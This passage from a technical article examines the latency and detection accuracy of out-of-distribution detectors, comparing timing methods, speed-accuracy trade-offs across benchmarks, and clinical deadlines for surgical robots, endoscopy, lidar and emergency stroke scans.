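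The VUNO study concludes from the totals that hand-crafted features are up to six times as fast as the network. But most of the network's time is spent on loading, which includes loading the model itself. A program that stays open between patients loads the model only once. Without the loading column, the network is faster on both processors.

The network's speed advantage is larger at higher resolutions because the hand-crafted features take much longer to calculate on large images. At full resolution, excluding loading time, the hand-crafted features take 381 ms, while the network takes 52 ms on a CPU or 16 ms on a GPU.

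Leaving out the whole loading column slightly understates the time per image, since the program must still read each new image. The study doesn't report image loading and model loading separately, but both methods read the same image files. If this takes equally long for both, it adds the same amount to each time and the network remains faster. The added time can't exceed 15 ms, which is the entire loading time for the hand-crafted method.

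On the CPU, the network takes 158 ms longer to load but saves 6 ms on each image, so in a program that stays open, it has taken less time in total from the 27th image onwards. A program that restarts for every image never reaches that point, so the study's totals are the right figures for it.

Two details make the size of the gap uncertain. The lowest resolution was an eighth of the original width and height for the hand-crafted features but a fixed 64 × 64 pixels for the network. For a photograph 2,000 pixels wide, an eighth is 250 pixels, so the hand-crafted method probably had more pixels to process. The description of the timing also doesn't mention waiting for the GPU to finish, so the GPU figure may be too low. The CPU figures would not have this problem, and they show the same reversal.

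The researchers call a check of nearly 200 ms a significant overhead, given that VUNO's own retinal software completes a full analysis in under two seconds on a CPU. With the model already loaded, the network would add about 10 ms, or 0.5% of two seconds, plus the time to read the image if the diagnostic program has not already done so.

The measured time can also include or exclude the backbone's forward pass. Lee and colleagues exclude it and time only the calculation of the score. This isolates the time the detector adds, but it can make small differences look important. If two detectors add 0.1 and 1 ms to a forward pass of 20 ms, one adds ten times as much as the other, but the totals are 20.1 and 21 ms, a difference of less than 5%.

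Timing only the neural network can also leave out much of the processing time. In *TransGHOST*, the network that finds the instruments takes 6 to 8 ms per frame. The complete step takes a median of 13.8 ms, because the program must also convert the network's output into a full-size map of the pixels to replace. The whole process, including reconstructing the hidden tissue, takes a median of 51.7 ms.

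### Why the average is not enough

Nataraj and colleagues set a limit of 100 ms from the arrival of a video frame to the finished image, based on earlier studies of delay in surgical video. The median time is 51.7 ms, but the 95th percentile is 85.5 ms and the 99th is 101.4 ms, so about one frame in 100 exceeds the limit. Because the camera records 30 frames per second, this happens about once every three seconds.

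A mean can hide slow frames just as a median can. If 98 frames take 50 ms and two take 750 ms, the mean is 64 ms, well below the limit. Nataraj and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a version that combined five earlier frames instead of using one. Its 95th percentile was 109 ms, compared with 96 ms for the simpler version, but its 99th percentile was 744 ms, compared with 120 ms. The slower version did not improve the image.

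Frames in *TransGHOST* take longer to process when the program has to align a larger area with an earlier frame. The area ranges from about 13,000 pixels for the tip of a small instrument to 1.35 million when two instruments are far apart. Alignment takes a median of 20.3 ms, with a 95th percentile of 46.3 ms, whereas finding the instruments takes almost the same time in every frame. Since instruments stay in place for many frames, the slow frames probably occur consecutively.

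OOD detectors can have the same problem if the amount of computation they do depends on the image. Computing the hand-crafted features in the VUNO study took 378 ms at full resolution and 13 ms at one-eighth resolution. If a clinic used cameras of different resolutions and did not resize the images, its latencies would vary widely too. Latency should vary much less for a detector that resizes every image to the same size and then runs a fixed number of forward passes.

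Percentiles also show whether a change speeds up the slowest samples. Nataraj and colleagues changed one stage of the alignment so that it sampled only a narrow band of pixels around the instruments. On held-out recordings, the median time fell from 61.0 to 55.9 ms, and the 95th percentile fell from 102.7 to 86.1 ms, which brought it below the limit.

Estimating a high percentile requires many measurements. The main test set contained 178 frames, so the 99th percentile depends on roughly the two slowest. The researchers also note that 101.4 ms exceeds the 100 ms limit by less than the variation between repeated measurements. The data therefore aren't enough to determine whether the 99th percentile is above or below the limit.

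Even a very high percentile of the measured times can be shorter than the worst-case time. If a detector meets its deadline in all of 1,000 independent test runs, the true rate of late results could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. For video at 30 frames per second, that would be about one late frame every 11 seconds. A guaranteed limit has to come from the design of the program and the hardware. TransGHOST, for example, stores only the 12 most recent frames, so choosing among them doesn't take longer as the operation goes on. This limits the work in one step but does not guarantee a maximum time for the whole program.

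A program can also meet its latency limit and still be too slow to keep up with its input. If TransGHOST finished each frame before starting the next, a typical time of 51.7 ms would allow about 19 frames per second, while the camera delivers 30. The program would have to skip frames or process several at once, or else a queue would form and the latency would keep rising.

### When a timing reflects the code

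Timing a detector measures one implementation, which may be slow even if the method is fast. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) timed 16 detectors on the same GPU, using a benchmark based on CIFAR-10. The table shows seven of them. The times cover the whole benchmark, including any set-up.

| Detector | Network runs per image | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1 forward pass | 19.2 s |
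| Softmax | 1 forward pass | 25.6 s |
| Energy | 1 forward pass | 26.9 s |
| ODIN | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | 39.1 s |
| TriScore | 3 forward passes, 3 short backward passes | 65.4 s |
| GEN | 1 forward pass | 84.8 s |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1 forward pass, then a search | 380.4 s |

TriScore, the researchers' own detector, combines an energy score with two other checks. One estimates how small a change in the features would undermine the predicted class, and the other tests whether flipping or cropping the image changes the probabilities. GEN is much simpler. It calculates a form of entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so this calculation should take almost no time after the forward pass.

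GEN needs only one forward pass, but it took longer than TriScore and more than three times as long as the softmax score. Gursoy and Mansard attribute this to extra processing in the code they used for GEN, and they advise readers to treat the table as a timing of implementations. The table is therefore not a good reason to reject GEN as a slow method. A better implementation should take about as long as the other detectors that use a single forward pass.

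The softmax score took a third longer than the maximum logit, although it requires only a few extra calculations on ten numbers. This suggests that the table isn't reliable for ranking detectors whose times are close.

Work that all detectors share, such as reading the images, can also make their speeds look more alike than they are. ODIN needs three network runs but took only 1.5 times as long as the softmax score, probably because every total includes this shared work. If ODIN's network runs took exactly three times as long as a single forward pass, the shared work would account for about 19 of the softmax score's 25.6 seconds.

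The k-nearest-neighbour result is harder to explain by the amount of computation. Lee and colleagues calculate that searching ImageNet's 1.3 million vectors adds only 64% to the computation of a forward pass. The detector here searched just 50,000 vectors but took 15 times as long as the softmax score. The backbones differ, so the two ratios are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the search ran inefficiently, perhaps on the CPU instead of the GPU.

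Comparing the measured time with the operation count helps show whether a slow detector could be made faster. If a detector needs few operations but takes a long time, an engineer can time each part of the program to find the delay, which may be easy to remove. A detector that needs thousands of network runs will remain slow however well someone programs it.

### Detection delay in a stream of data

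Some detectors monitor a continuous stream, such as a robot's sensor readings, for changes. The relevant measure for these detectors is the detection delay, the time from the start of a change to the alarm. This delay depends on how quickly the scores rise, where the threshold is set, and how fast the computer is.

Suppose a sensor fails and the scores at the next five time steps are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The alarm comes at the fourth step with a threshold of 0.6 and at the second step with a threshold of 0.3, although the detector does the same computation in both cases.

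*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured this delay in a simulated spacecraft landing. A program that had learned to land by trial and error controlled the spacecraft. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, and tested eight detectors on 20 landings per fault. Each fault began at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps. If a detector raised no alarm, the researchers recorded the maximum delay of 334 steps.

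The table gives the averages over all nine faults for four of the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 87.4% | 271.9 steps |
| Time-series features | 83.9% | 49.2 steps |
| Mahalanobis | 64.9% | 108.9 steps |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | 49.5% | 145.5 steps |

PEDM uses several networks to predict the spacecraft's next state, and its score is the error of the closest prediction. It had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors but also the longest delay, mainly because of its threshold. Mittag and colleagues set that threshold to PEDM's highest score in a separate set of normal landings, while for most of the other detectors they used a high percentile of the normal scores. PEDM often gave faulty steps higher scores than normal ones, but those scores stayed below the threshold until late in the landing. AUROC is calculated without a threshold,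 so it doesn't reflect this problem.

The detector based on time-series features summarises the recent readings, for example by their average and how much they vary. When a fault exaggerated the spacecraft's movements, this detector had an AUROC of 90% and raised the alarm after 27 steps on average. PEDM had an AUROC of 93% but took 297 steps.

If the spacecraft takes a reading every 20 ms, PEDM's average delay of 271.9 steps would be 5.4 seconds, and the time-series detector's would be about one second. Halving the computation per step from 2 ms to 1 ms would make the alarm only 1 ms earlier. Lowering PEDM's threshold could make it seconds earlier, but with more false alarms.

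A detector that flagged every step would have no delay, so a short delay is not always a sign of a good detector. One fault in the benchmark exaggerated the spacecraft's movements only when the main engine fired. PEDM recorded the maximum delay on all 20 landings with this fault. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, had the shortest average delay, at 146 steps. But its AUROC for this fault was 47%, slightly worse than chance, so its earlier alarms are little evidence that it had detected the fault.

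## Whether slower detectors detect better

One detector dominates another if it is at least as fast and detects bad inputs at least as well, and is better in at least one of these respects. The choice between them is then easy.

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* gives timings for four detectors on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small everyday images. The AUROC and FPR95 are averages over six sets of OOD images.

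| Detector | Time per image | AUROC (higher is better) | FPR95 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.175 ms | 92.19% | 27.52% |
| ViM | 0.271 ms | 91.88% | 31.65% |
| NAC | 0.681 ms | 93.37% | 22.49% |
| KAN detector | 2.216 ms | 94.12% | 25.75% |

ViM combines the energy score with a check for unusual features, and NAC uses gradients from the backbone. The nearest-neighbour detector is faster than ViM and has a higher AUROC, so it dominates ViM. When accuracy is measured by AUROC, none of the three detectors other than ViM dominates another. Those three form the speed-accuracy frontier, the set of detectors that no other detector dominates.

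Along this frontier, AUROC rises from 92.19% for nearest neighbours, which takes 0.175 ms per image, to 93.37% for NAC at 0.681 ms and 94.12% for the KAN detector at 2.216 ms. The best choice is therefore nearest neighbours if an engineer can spare 0.5 ms per image, NAC with 1 ms, and the KAN detector with 3 ms.

A frontier always rises from left to right, because it leaves out every detector that is slower than another without being better. It would rise even if speed and accuracy were unrelated, so a fair test of whether slower detectors detect better has to include the detectors the frontier leaves out.

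### The evidence for a trade-off

Amit, Levy and colleagues (2020) described a trade-off between speed and detection in *FOOD*, which they believed was the first paper to compare inference times for leading OOD detectors. They used CIFAR-100, a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms. The detectors that caught more OOD images than their own method, also called FOOD, were much slower. Detectors that perturb the input took more than four times as long as FOOD.

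*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* likewise reports a positive correlation between inference time and AUROC. The correlation coefficient is about 0.9 for the four detectors in the table, but four are too few to establish a pattern. Ranking them by running time gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC, except that one neighbouring pair, nearest neighbours and ViM, is swapped. Four of the 24 possible rankings match the order of running times at least this well, so a match this close would occur one time in six even if speed and accuracy were unrelated.

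The choice of which detectors to time also favours a positive correlation. The paper compared its KAN detector with 22 existing ones on CIFAR-10 but timed only the three with the highest AUROC. This excluded any slow detector with poor results, and the full results include some likely examples. ODIN, which needs three network runs, has an AUROC of 86.26%, while the softmax score reaches 89.83% with one. A version of the Mahalanobis detector that perturbs the input and measures distances in many layers of the backbone reaches only 69.41%.

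The ranking of the two slowest detectors in the table depends on the metric. NAC is faster than the KAN detector and also better by FPR95. Neither ranking is secure, because the two detectors' spreads across three separately trained backbones overlap on both metrics.

The AUROC for each set of OOD images shows where the KAN detector gains its lead.

| OOD images | NAC | KAN detector | Difference |
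|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 89.83% | 90.06% | +0.23 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 92.02% | 91.92% | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 94.86% | 97.86% | +3.00 |
| House numbers (far) | 96.06% | 97.39% | +1.33 |
| Textures (far) | 95.64% | 95.85% | +0.21 |
| Places (far) | 91.85% | 91.64% | −0.21 |

Two thirds of the lead comes from handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs. On the two near-OOD sets, the detectors are practically tied, although one takes more than three times as long as the other.

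A change in the code could also reorder the running times. A simpler type of curve made a KAN's forward pass about 3.3 times as fast. If the whole KAN detector sped up by that factor, it would take 0.67 ms, slightly less than NAC. If its AUROC also stayed the same, the slowest of the four detectors would no longer be the most accurate by that metric.

On other everyday images, the results are mixed. When the backbone was trained on CIFAR-100, the KAN detector and NAC scored almost the same, at 83.44% and 83.36%. On near-OOD images, the plain softmax score, which needs the least computation, reached 80.27%, while the KAN detector, which runs 101 additional networks, reached 77.17%. The KAN detector did better on ImageNet, with 78.52% against 76.28% for NAC and 67.71% for the softmax score. The ImageNet result is the paper's strongest evidence for using more computation, but the published running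 times cover only CIFAR-10.

### The same detector on intensive-care records

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* also tested the KAN detector on records of intensive-care patients. In one test, the researchers created OOD records by multiplying a single measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000, and repeated this 100 times for each factor with different measurements. In the other two tests, they trained the model on one group, either white patients or patients over 70, and treated everyone else as OOD. They removed ethnicity or age from the records so that a detector could not use it directly.

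| Difference from the training data | KAN detector | Mahalanobis | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement × 10 | 64.6% | 59.9% | 50.9% |
| One measurement × 100 | 83.0% | 79.5% | 55.8% |
| One measurement × 1,000 | 89.8% | 87.5% | 71.3% |
| Ethnicity | 61.4% | 58.5% | 48.4% |
| Age | 50.5% | 50.8% | 48.1% |

The KAN detector scores highest on the altered measurements, with an average AUROC of 79.13% against 75.63% for the Mahalanobis detector. It also scores highest on ethnicity, though the spreads overlap. On age, all the detectors are close to chance, including the KAN detector with its 30 partitions.

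These results support using the KAN detector to catch gross errors in a record, such as a value entered in the wrong unit. The researchers did not time the detectors on patient records, so the results don't show how much extra time the improvement takes. The low scores for age and ethnicity are hard to interpret. If the model's predictions are just as reliable for a patient of 60 as for one of 75, the younger patient is not OOD in the sense used here, and there is no reason for a detector to flag that patient.

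### Giving one detector more computation

Comparing different detectors mixes the effect of computation with the effect of the method. Varying only the amount of computation within one method is more informative. The KAN detector allows this because each partition adds one network.

| Partitions | Networks run per image | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 90.39% |
| 10 | 11 | 94.12% |
| 20 | 21 | 94.10% |
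| 30 | 31 | 94.05% |

Increasing the number of partitions from five to ten adds almost four points, but increasing it from ten to 30 adds nothing, even though it nearly triples the number of networks. More computation helps only until the partitions describe the training data well enough.

The nearest-neighbour detector can save time in a similar way. Using a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images cuts the work of an exact search to about a tenth, and the AUROC fell only from 92.19% to 91.72%. With a hundredth of the images, it fell to 88.94%. The diffusion detector described earlier lost an average of 0.6 points when it made a quarter as many reconstructions. In the VUNO study, both methods already had an AUROC of 100%, so more computation could not have improved it.

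A detector can also improve without taking longer. FOOD runs in about the same time as the softmax score, but in the CIFAR-100 test it caught 89% of the OOD images on average, compared with 25% for the softmax score. A Mahalanobis detector without perturbation was slightly slower than FOOD and caught 74%. Amit and colleagues improved detection by doing more work before deployment. They replaced the network's last layer with one that models the typical features of each class. They also altered familiar images until the network scored them as unfamiliar, then used these images to train a small additional output that recognises OOD inputs.

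### Thirteen detectors on two computers

In a 2023 benchmark of 13 detectors, running time and accuracy had no consistent relationship. The detectors were tested on a powerful workstation and on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. On each computer, they ran once with the GPU and once on the CPU alone. The familiar images were handwritten digits in one test and CIFAR-10 in the other.

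No detector outperformed all the others across the tests. Five ran quickly and had relatively high AUROC: softmax, maximum logit, energy, ViM and ReAct, which limits unusually large features before calculating the energy score. The benchmark paper recommends these five as a safe choice for most applications. Nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis and Gram often had a high AUROC too, but took longer.

Gram compares the correlations between features in each layer with the range seen in training. When the familiar images were handwritten digits, it was the slowest detector on both GPUs. Although it did the same computation on far-OOD and near-OOD images, it had the highest AUROC on far-OOD images, which put it on the frontier, while on near-OOD images every other detector was faster and had a higher AUROC.

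The hardware also changed which detectors were slow. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector (in its version with perturbation) each need two forward passes and a backward pass, which made them among the slowest detectors on the CPUs. GPUs greatly speed up these passes, but several other detectors gained less because they rely on software that runs partly on the CPU. When handwritten digits were the familiar images, the Mahalanobis detector had the highest near-OOD AUROC on all the hardware. It was the slowest on the CPUs but relatively fast on the GPUs, so an engineer who rejected it after a test on a CPU might choose it for a device with a GPU.

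Gram could not run on the Jetson Nano with the larger network used for CIFAR-10 because it ran out of memory. The size of the network also affects how much the choice of detector changes the total time. With the small network for handwritten digits, some detectors accounted for nearly all of the total time on a GPU, but most accounted for a smaller share with the larger network because its forward pass took longer.

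These times are all amortised over batches of 128 images for the digits and 32 for CIFAR-10. The detectors' ranking by speed could differ in a clinic that processes one image at a time.

### Medical images

The medical benchmarks by Gutbrod and colleagues give a wider comparison of detection quality, covering 24 detectors on three tasks: classifying cells in microscope images of tumours, recognising instruments in surgical videos, and identifying Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans of the brain. The table shows the average near-OOD AUROC for eight detectors and the computation each one needs.

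| Detector | Computation per image | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | At least 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass, then distances | 96.1% |
| ViM | 1 forward pass, then a projection | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 1 forward pass, then distances | 78.6% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1 forward pass, then a search | 71.6% |
| ODIN | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | 54.2% |
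| Softmax | 1 forward pass | 53.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 forward pass, then repeats of the last layer | 53.0% |
| Energy | 1 forward pass | 48.8% |

ODIN runs the network additional times but improves on the softmax score by only one point, while ViM improves on it by more than 27 points with a single forward pass. The information a detector uses seems to matter more here than the amount of computation. The detectors near the top of the table use the backbone's features, while those near the bottom use only its probabilities or raw scores. On the brain scans, detectors based on features averaged an AUROC of 92%, and those based on probabilities or raw scores averaged 52%.

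Gutbrod and colleagues found the opposite pattern on ImageNet, where detectors based on probabilities or raw scores did better. They suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so their features may form more compact groups. A ranking of detectors on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide for a hospital, even if it includes running times.

Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *TS-OOD*, found a similar advantage for feature-based detectors on time series, such as recordings from motion sensors. They trained networks on half of the classes in each of 13 datasets and used the other half as OOD data. Most of the popular detectors were unreliable, but several that modelled the backbone's features did better.

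The detector at the top of the medical table is the best evidence that extra computation can improve detection. It beats the simpler Mahalanobis detector by more than 17 points. However, Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. They attribute it largely to the network's early layers, which respond to basic properties such as edges and colours. These properties often change when a hospital uses a different scanner or stain.

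The tumour images support this explanation. In five of the seven near-OOD sets, the images came from a different scanner or laboratory as well as a different type of tumour, and the AUROC was about 99% or higher. In the other two sets, the tumour type changed but the scanner and laboratory did not, and Gutbrod and colleagues measured AUROCs of 71.5% and 73.8%. A detector that recognises unfamiliar scanners is useful, but it may miss a new disease in images from the usual equipment.

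The first forward pass already computes the features of the early layers, so if these account for most of the improvement, a detector could use them without the slow perturbation step. The detector also learns how much weight to give each layer from validation images that include OOD examples, so a hospital would need such examples before it could use the detector in this form. The detector reached only 69.41% on CIFAR-10, so its extra computation does not help everywhere.

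### A detector that takes up to 28 seconds

The detectors above differ mostly by milliseconds. In *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) tested much slower ones on 3D CT scans of the head. They adapted the diffusion detector described earlier by adding a network that compresses each scan, because a whole scan contains too many values for the original method to be practical. The diffusion model removes noise from the compressed scan, and the compression network expands the result to full size for comparison with the original. The detector makes 50 reconstructions per scan, which takes about 2,500 evaluations of the diffusion model with the fast sampler.

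The researchers used 683 head scans for training and validation, and 47 from a different source as familiar test scans. For far-OOD inputs, they used ten other kinds of scan, such as lung CTs and heart MRIs. For near-OOD inputs, they altered the 47 test scans to imitate errors in scanning or processing. They added noise, removed slices or the skull, changed the brightness or background, and flipped the head in each direction.

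They compared the diffusion detector with a transformer, which estimates how probable the compressed scan is, given the training data. The table shows the AUROC for each version. The second column is an unweighted average over all 24 kinds of OOD input, 10 far and 14 near.

| Detector and degree of compression | Time per scan | Average | Faint noise | Moderate noise | Left-right flip | Brightness cut to 1% |
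|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4,096-fold | 0.6 s | 90.2% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Transformer, 512-fold | 2.2 s | 58.7% | 48.1% | 57.5% | 49.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion, 4,096-fold | 12.7 s | 96.4% | 54.5% | 100% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Diffusion, 512-fold | 14.5 s | 96.5% | 59.3% | 100% | 61.2% | 100% |
| Diffusion, 64-fold | 28.2 s | 84.5% | 59.7% | 100% | 53.5% | 0.3% |

Every version takes less than 30 seconds. The 12.7-second diffusion detector scores at least 99.8% on 22 of the 24 kinds of OOD input. It takes about 21 times as long as the fastest transformer but is clearly better on several near-OOD inputs. For example, it separates scans with moderate noise perfectly, while the transformer does slightly worse than chance. Both are almost perfect on far-OOD scans, so the extra 12 seconds barely improve detection.

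Three faster detectors, including the 0.6-second transformer, have better average scores than the slowest one. The slowest detector's AUROC on darkened scans was 0.3%, meaning that it scored almost all of them as more familiar than the normal scans. Graham and colleagues suggest that at its lower compression, the same amount of noise hides less of the image, so the model could accurately restore even unfamiliar scans if they were mostly black. The slower transformer also did much worse than the faster one, probably because weaker compression leaves more fine detail, which can make it less sensitive to the scan's content.

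Repeating a weak method doesn't necessarily help either. In *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to mark bleeds in head scans and tested whether the networks' confidence could separate real bleeds from false detections. On scans with reduced brightness, the AUROC was 33% for a single network, 36% for an ensemble of five and 35% for five passes with dropout. With all three methods, confidence tended to be higher for false detections than for real bleeds. The transformer detector in the same study, which checks the scan itself, separated the darkened scans from normal ones perfectly.

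No version of the diffusion detector was reliable on faint noise or left-right flips, where the AUROC ranged from 54% to 61%. The transformer in the study of bleeds also did poorly, scoring 49% on faint noise and 55% on left-right flips. Missing faint noise may do little harm, because in that study noise did not make the networks' confidence any less useful for separating real bleeds from false ones.

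A left-right flip is more dangerous, because the model could find a bleed but report it on the wrong side of the head. The two halves of a head look so similar that a flipped scan can look like a normal scan of another patient. A detector that only compares a scan with typical heads therefore has little information for detecting the flip, however long it runs.

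## How long a case can wait

A detector that takes 28 seconds per scan is far too slow to guide a surgical robot, but nobody would notice the delay on a scan that a radiologist won't read until the next day.

A deadline is the time by which a detector's verdict must arrive to be useful. After a hard deadline, a verdict is useless or the delay is dangerous, while after a soft deadline the verdict loses value gradually. Slack is the time before the deadline that would go unused anyway. If a scan arrives at 9:00 and a radiologist opens it at 9:40, a detector that finishes at 9:01 has used one of the 40 minutes of slack and delayed nobody. Hospitals have hard deadlines, soft deadlines and slack, sometimes for the same type of scan.

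### Surgical robots

The robot in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* moves a needle towards an injection site in the retina. A light-based probe in the needle records a signal from the tissue at each depth, and a network finds the surface of the retina in that signal to measure its distance from the needle. If the signal is corrupted, the distance can be wrong and the robot could injure the eye. The detector must therefore reject a corrupted signal before the robot acts on the distance.

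The probe records about 700 depth signals per second, and the detector checks them in groups of ten, processing each group as a small image. It runs each image through a network trained on everyday photographs, measures a Mahalanobis distance at nine layers and adds up the distances. The researchers fitted the detector to 334 normal images from three pig eyes and gave it no corrupted ones.

They then tested it on a fourth eye. In the first test, they corrupted up to 90% of 2,000 images in eight ways, such as adding noise or stripes, and let each detector discard the most suspicious images. With the Mahalanobis detector, the error in the distances estimated from the remaining images stayed almost constant. Four other detectors, including one based on the distance network's own uncertainty, did worse than no detector because they discarded good images and kept bad ones. A detector trained on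 artificial corruption did as well as the Mahalanobis detector, but its training had included four of the eight types, and the Mahalanobis detector was better on the other four.

The second test used 258 images with real corruption and 258 normal ones. The Mahalanobis detector again did best, and the detector trained on artificial corruption did much worse. Some of the corrupted images that the Mahalanobis detector missed contained structures resembling a retina.

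The first test made the task easier than it would be in an operation. Each detector discarded exactly as many images as the researchers had corrupted, but a surgeon would not know that number. A threshold fixed in advance could discard too many or too few images.

The paper describes the detector's latency as minimal but gives no measured time. Ten signals take about 14 ms to record, so a detector that checks each group once must finish within 14 ms to keep up. The recording time also adds to the delay. If the needle advances at 1 mm per second and the detector takes 10 ms, the result arrives 24 ms after recording began. The needle has by then moved 24 micrometres, more than six of the probe's 3.7-micrometre depth steps. The robot could wait for each result before using a new distance, but it would be steering by an older distance in the meantime.

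### Endoscopy video

In an endoscopy, a doctor examines the gut with a small camera, and software can mark suspicious tissue on the live video. At 60 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 16.7 ms. In *woma*, Tran and Dang (2026) designed a system to fit this limit. A shared network extracts features from each frame, and smaller networks use them for separate tasks, such as finding polyps or naming the part of the gut in view. Tran and Dang divided the time as follows.

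| Part of the system | Time allowed per frame |
|---|---|
| Shared network, including the layers that combine its features | At most 8 ms |
| Networks for the separate tasks | About 5 ms |
| Processing across several frames | About 2 ms |
| Safety margin | About 1.7 ms |

They chose 60 frames per second because it is the highest rate they expect from endoscopy equipment. At 25 frames per second, the limit would be 40 ms per frame.

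This budget doesn't include an OOD detector. A score calculated from the shared network's existing output could fit into the 1.7 ms margin, but a second run of that network could not, since one run took about 2.5 ms in one of the timed settings. The finished system is faster than the budget required. It processes about 100 frames per second on one workstation GPU, or one every 10 ms, which leaves nearly 7 ms for a detector on the same hardware.

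A single late frame does little harm in endoscopy, because a polyp usually stays in view for many frames. The time limit per frame is still strict, because delays add up. At 60 frames per second, a program that needs 20 ms per frame is one second behind after five seconds of video, unless it skips frames.

Even a program that keeps up with its input can have a long detection delay, as the detectors in the simulated spacecraft landing did. In *TRUE-Colon*, Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026) tested four polyp detectors on complete colonoscopy videos, with thresholds set so that each detector raised a false alarm on 4% to 5% of the frames without a polyp. The detectors first marked a polyp an average of 38 to 64 frames after it came into view. At 30 frames per second, that is 1.3 to 2.1 seconds, far longer than the computation for one frame.

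The delay arose because the detectors did not recognise the polyps in the earliest frames, where they may be only partly visible. Its length depended heavily on the threshold. One detector took an average of 103 frames to detect a polyp at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1.7% of frames, and 57 at one that gave them on 4.3%. An OOD detector for video would face the same trade-off between delay and false alarms. The test included only 21 polyps, too few to rank the four detectors reliably.

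### Vehicles

A self-driving car has more time per input than an endoscopy system, but it also has to keep up with a stream of data. Many self-driving cars use lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. A lidar that completes ten scans per second leaves 100 ms to process each scan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a program that checks lidar scans for false measurements caused by mirrors, which can make a car detect another car that isn't there. This task is narrower than general OOD detection, but the timing problem is the same. The researchers measured how long the check takes when the processor splits the work into different numbers of parallel threads.

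| Threads | Mean time | 99th percentile | Scans finished within 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms | 129.7 ms | 72.3% |
| 4 | 62 ms | 98.4 ms | 99.2% |
| 8 | 56 ms | 92.4 ms | 99.5% |
| 16 | 64 ms | 109.7 ms | 97.8% |

With one thread, the check takes less than 100 ms on average, but more than a quarter of the scans exceed that limit. Eight threads give the best result, though one scan in 200 is still late, or one every 20 seconds at ten scans per second. The check is slower with 16 threads than with eight.

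The car must also detect real objects in the same 100 ms. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a standard object detector took an average of 48 ms per scan on a GPU before compression. If the mirror check ran after this detector, the two would take an average of 104 ms, which is over the limit. They could plausibly run at the same time, because *MirrorGuard* runs on an ordinary processor and leaves the GPU free. The average would then be closer to 56 ms.

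### Emergency scans

In a severe form of stroke, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter in an operation called thrombectomy. The deadline for the operation is soft, because it can help for many hours but helps less the longer the brain goes without blood.

Two studies estimate how much healthy life the average patient who has the operation loses to a delay. *Public health and cost consequences of time delays* estimates that treatment ten minutes earlier gains 39 days of life without disability (range 23 to 53), or about four days per minute. *Healthy life year costs of treatment speed* gives a higher figure for patients treated early, with each ten-minute delay between arriving at the hospital and the start of the operation associated with a loss of 1.8 months of healthy life, or 2.2 hours per second. If a detector delayed the operation by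 30 seconds, the loss would be about two days by the first estimate and nearly three by the second.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* cites a combined analysis of five trials, in which each hour of delay reduced the odds of a better outcome by 16%. The operation's benefit remained statistically significant for 7 hours and 18 minutes after the first symptoms. Later trials found a benefit up to 24 hours in patients whose brain scans showed tissue doctors could still save.

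Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, found a smaller effect in 288 patients at one hospital in China. Each hour of delay raised the odds of a worse outcome by 8%, whereas the trial figure corresponds to about 19%. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the trial figure comes only from patients in whom the operation restored most of the blood flow.

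Using these figures to estimate the harm from a 30-second detector requires two more assumptions. The first is that the operation starts 30 seconds later. Qiao and colleagues report a median of 61 minutes between arrival and the operation, and if the surgical team is still preparing when the detector finishes, the detector causes no delay. The second is that the patient needs the operation, which most people scanned for a suspected stroke do not. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses 12.5% as the share of scans of the brain's arteries that show a large blockage. Even if all these patients had the operation, a loss of two days each would average about six hours per person scanned.

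A lung embolism, a clot in an artery of the lungs, also has a soft deadline, but the evidence for it is less precise. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* cites a survey in which emergency doctors wanted a preliminary reading of the scan within 20 minutes, while heads of radiology considered 60 minutes acceptable.

Delayed treatment seems dangerous, though it is hard to say how dangerous. In *The Effect of Early Anticoagulation Therapy in Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, a study of 345 patients, 7.3% of those who received blood thinners early died in hospital, compared with 11.9% of all patients. That implies a rate of nearly 18% among those treated late. However, the late group was sicker to begin with. A third had a weakened right side of the heart, compared with 22% of the early group, so some of the additional deaths may reflect the severity of the embolism and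 not the delay.

### Routine scans

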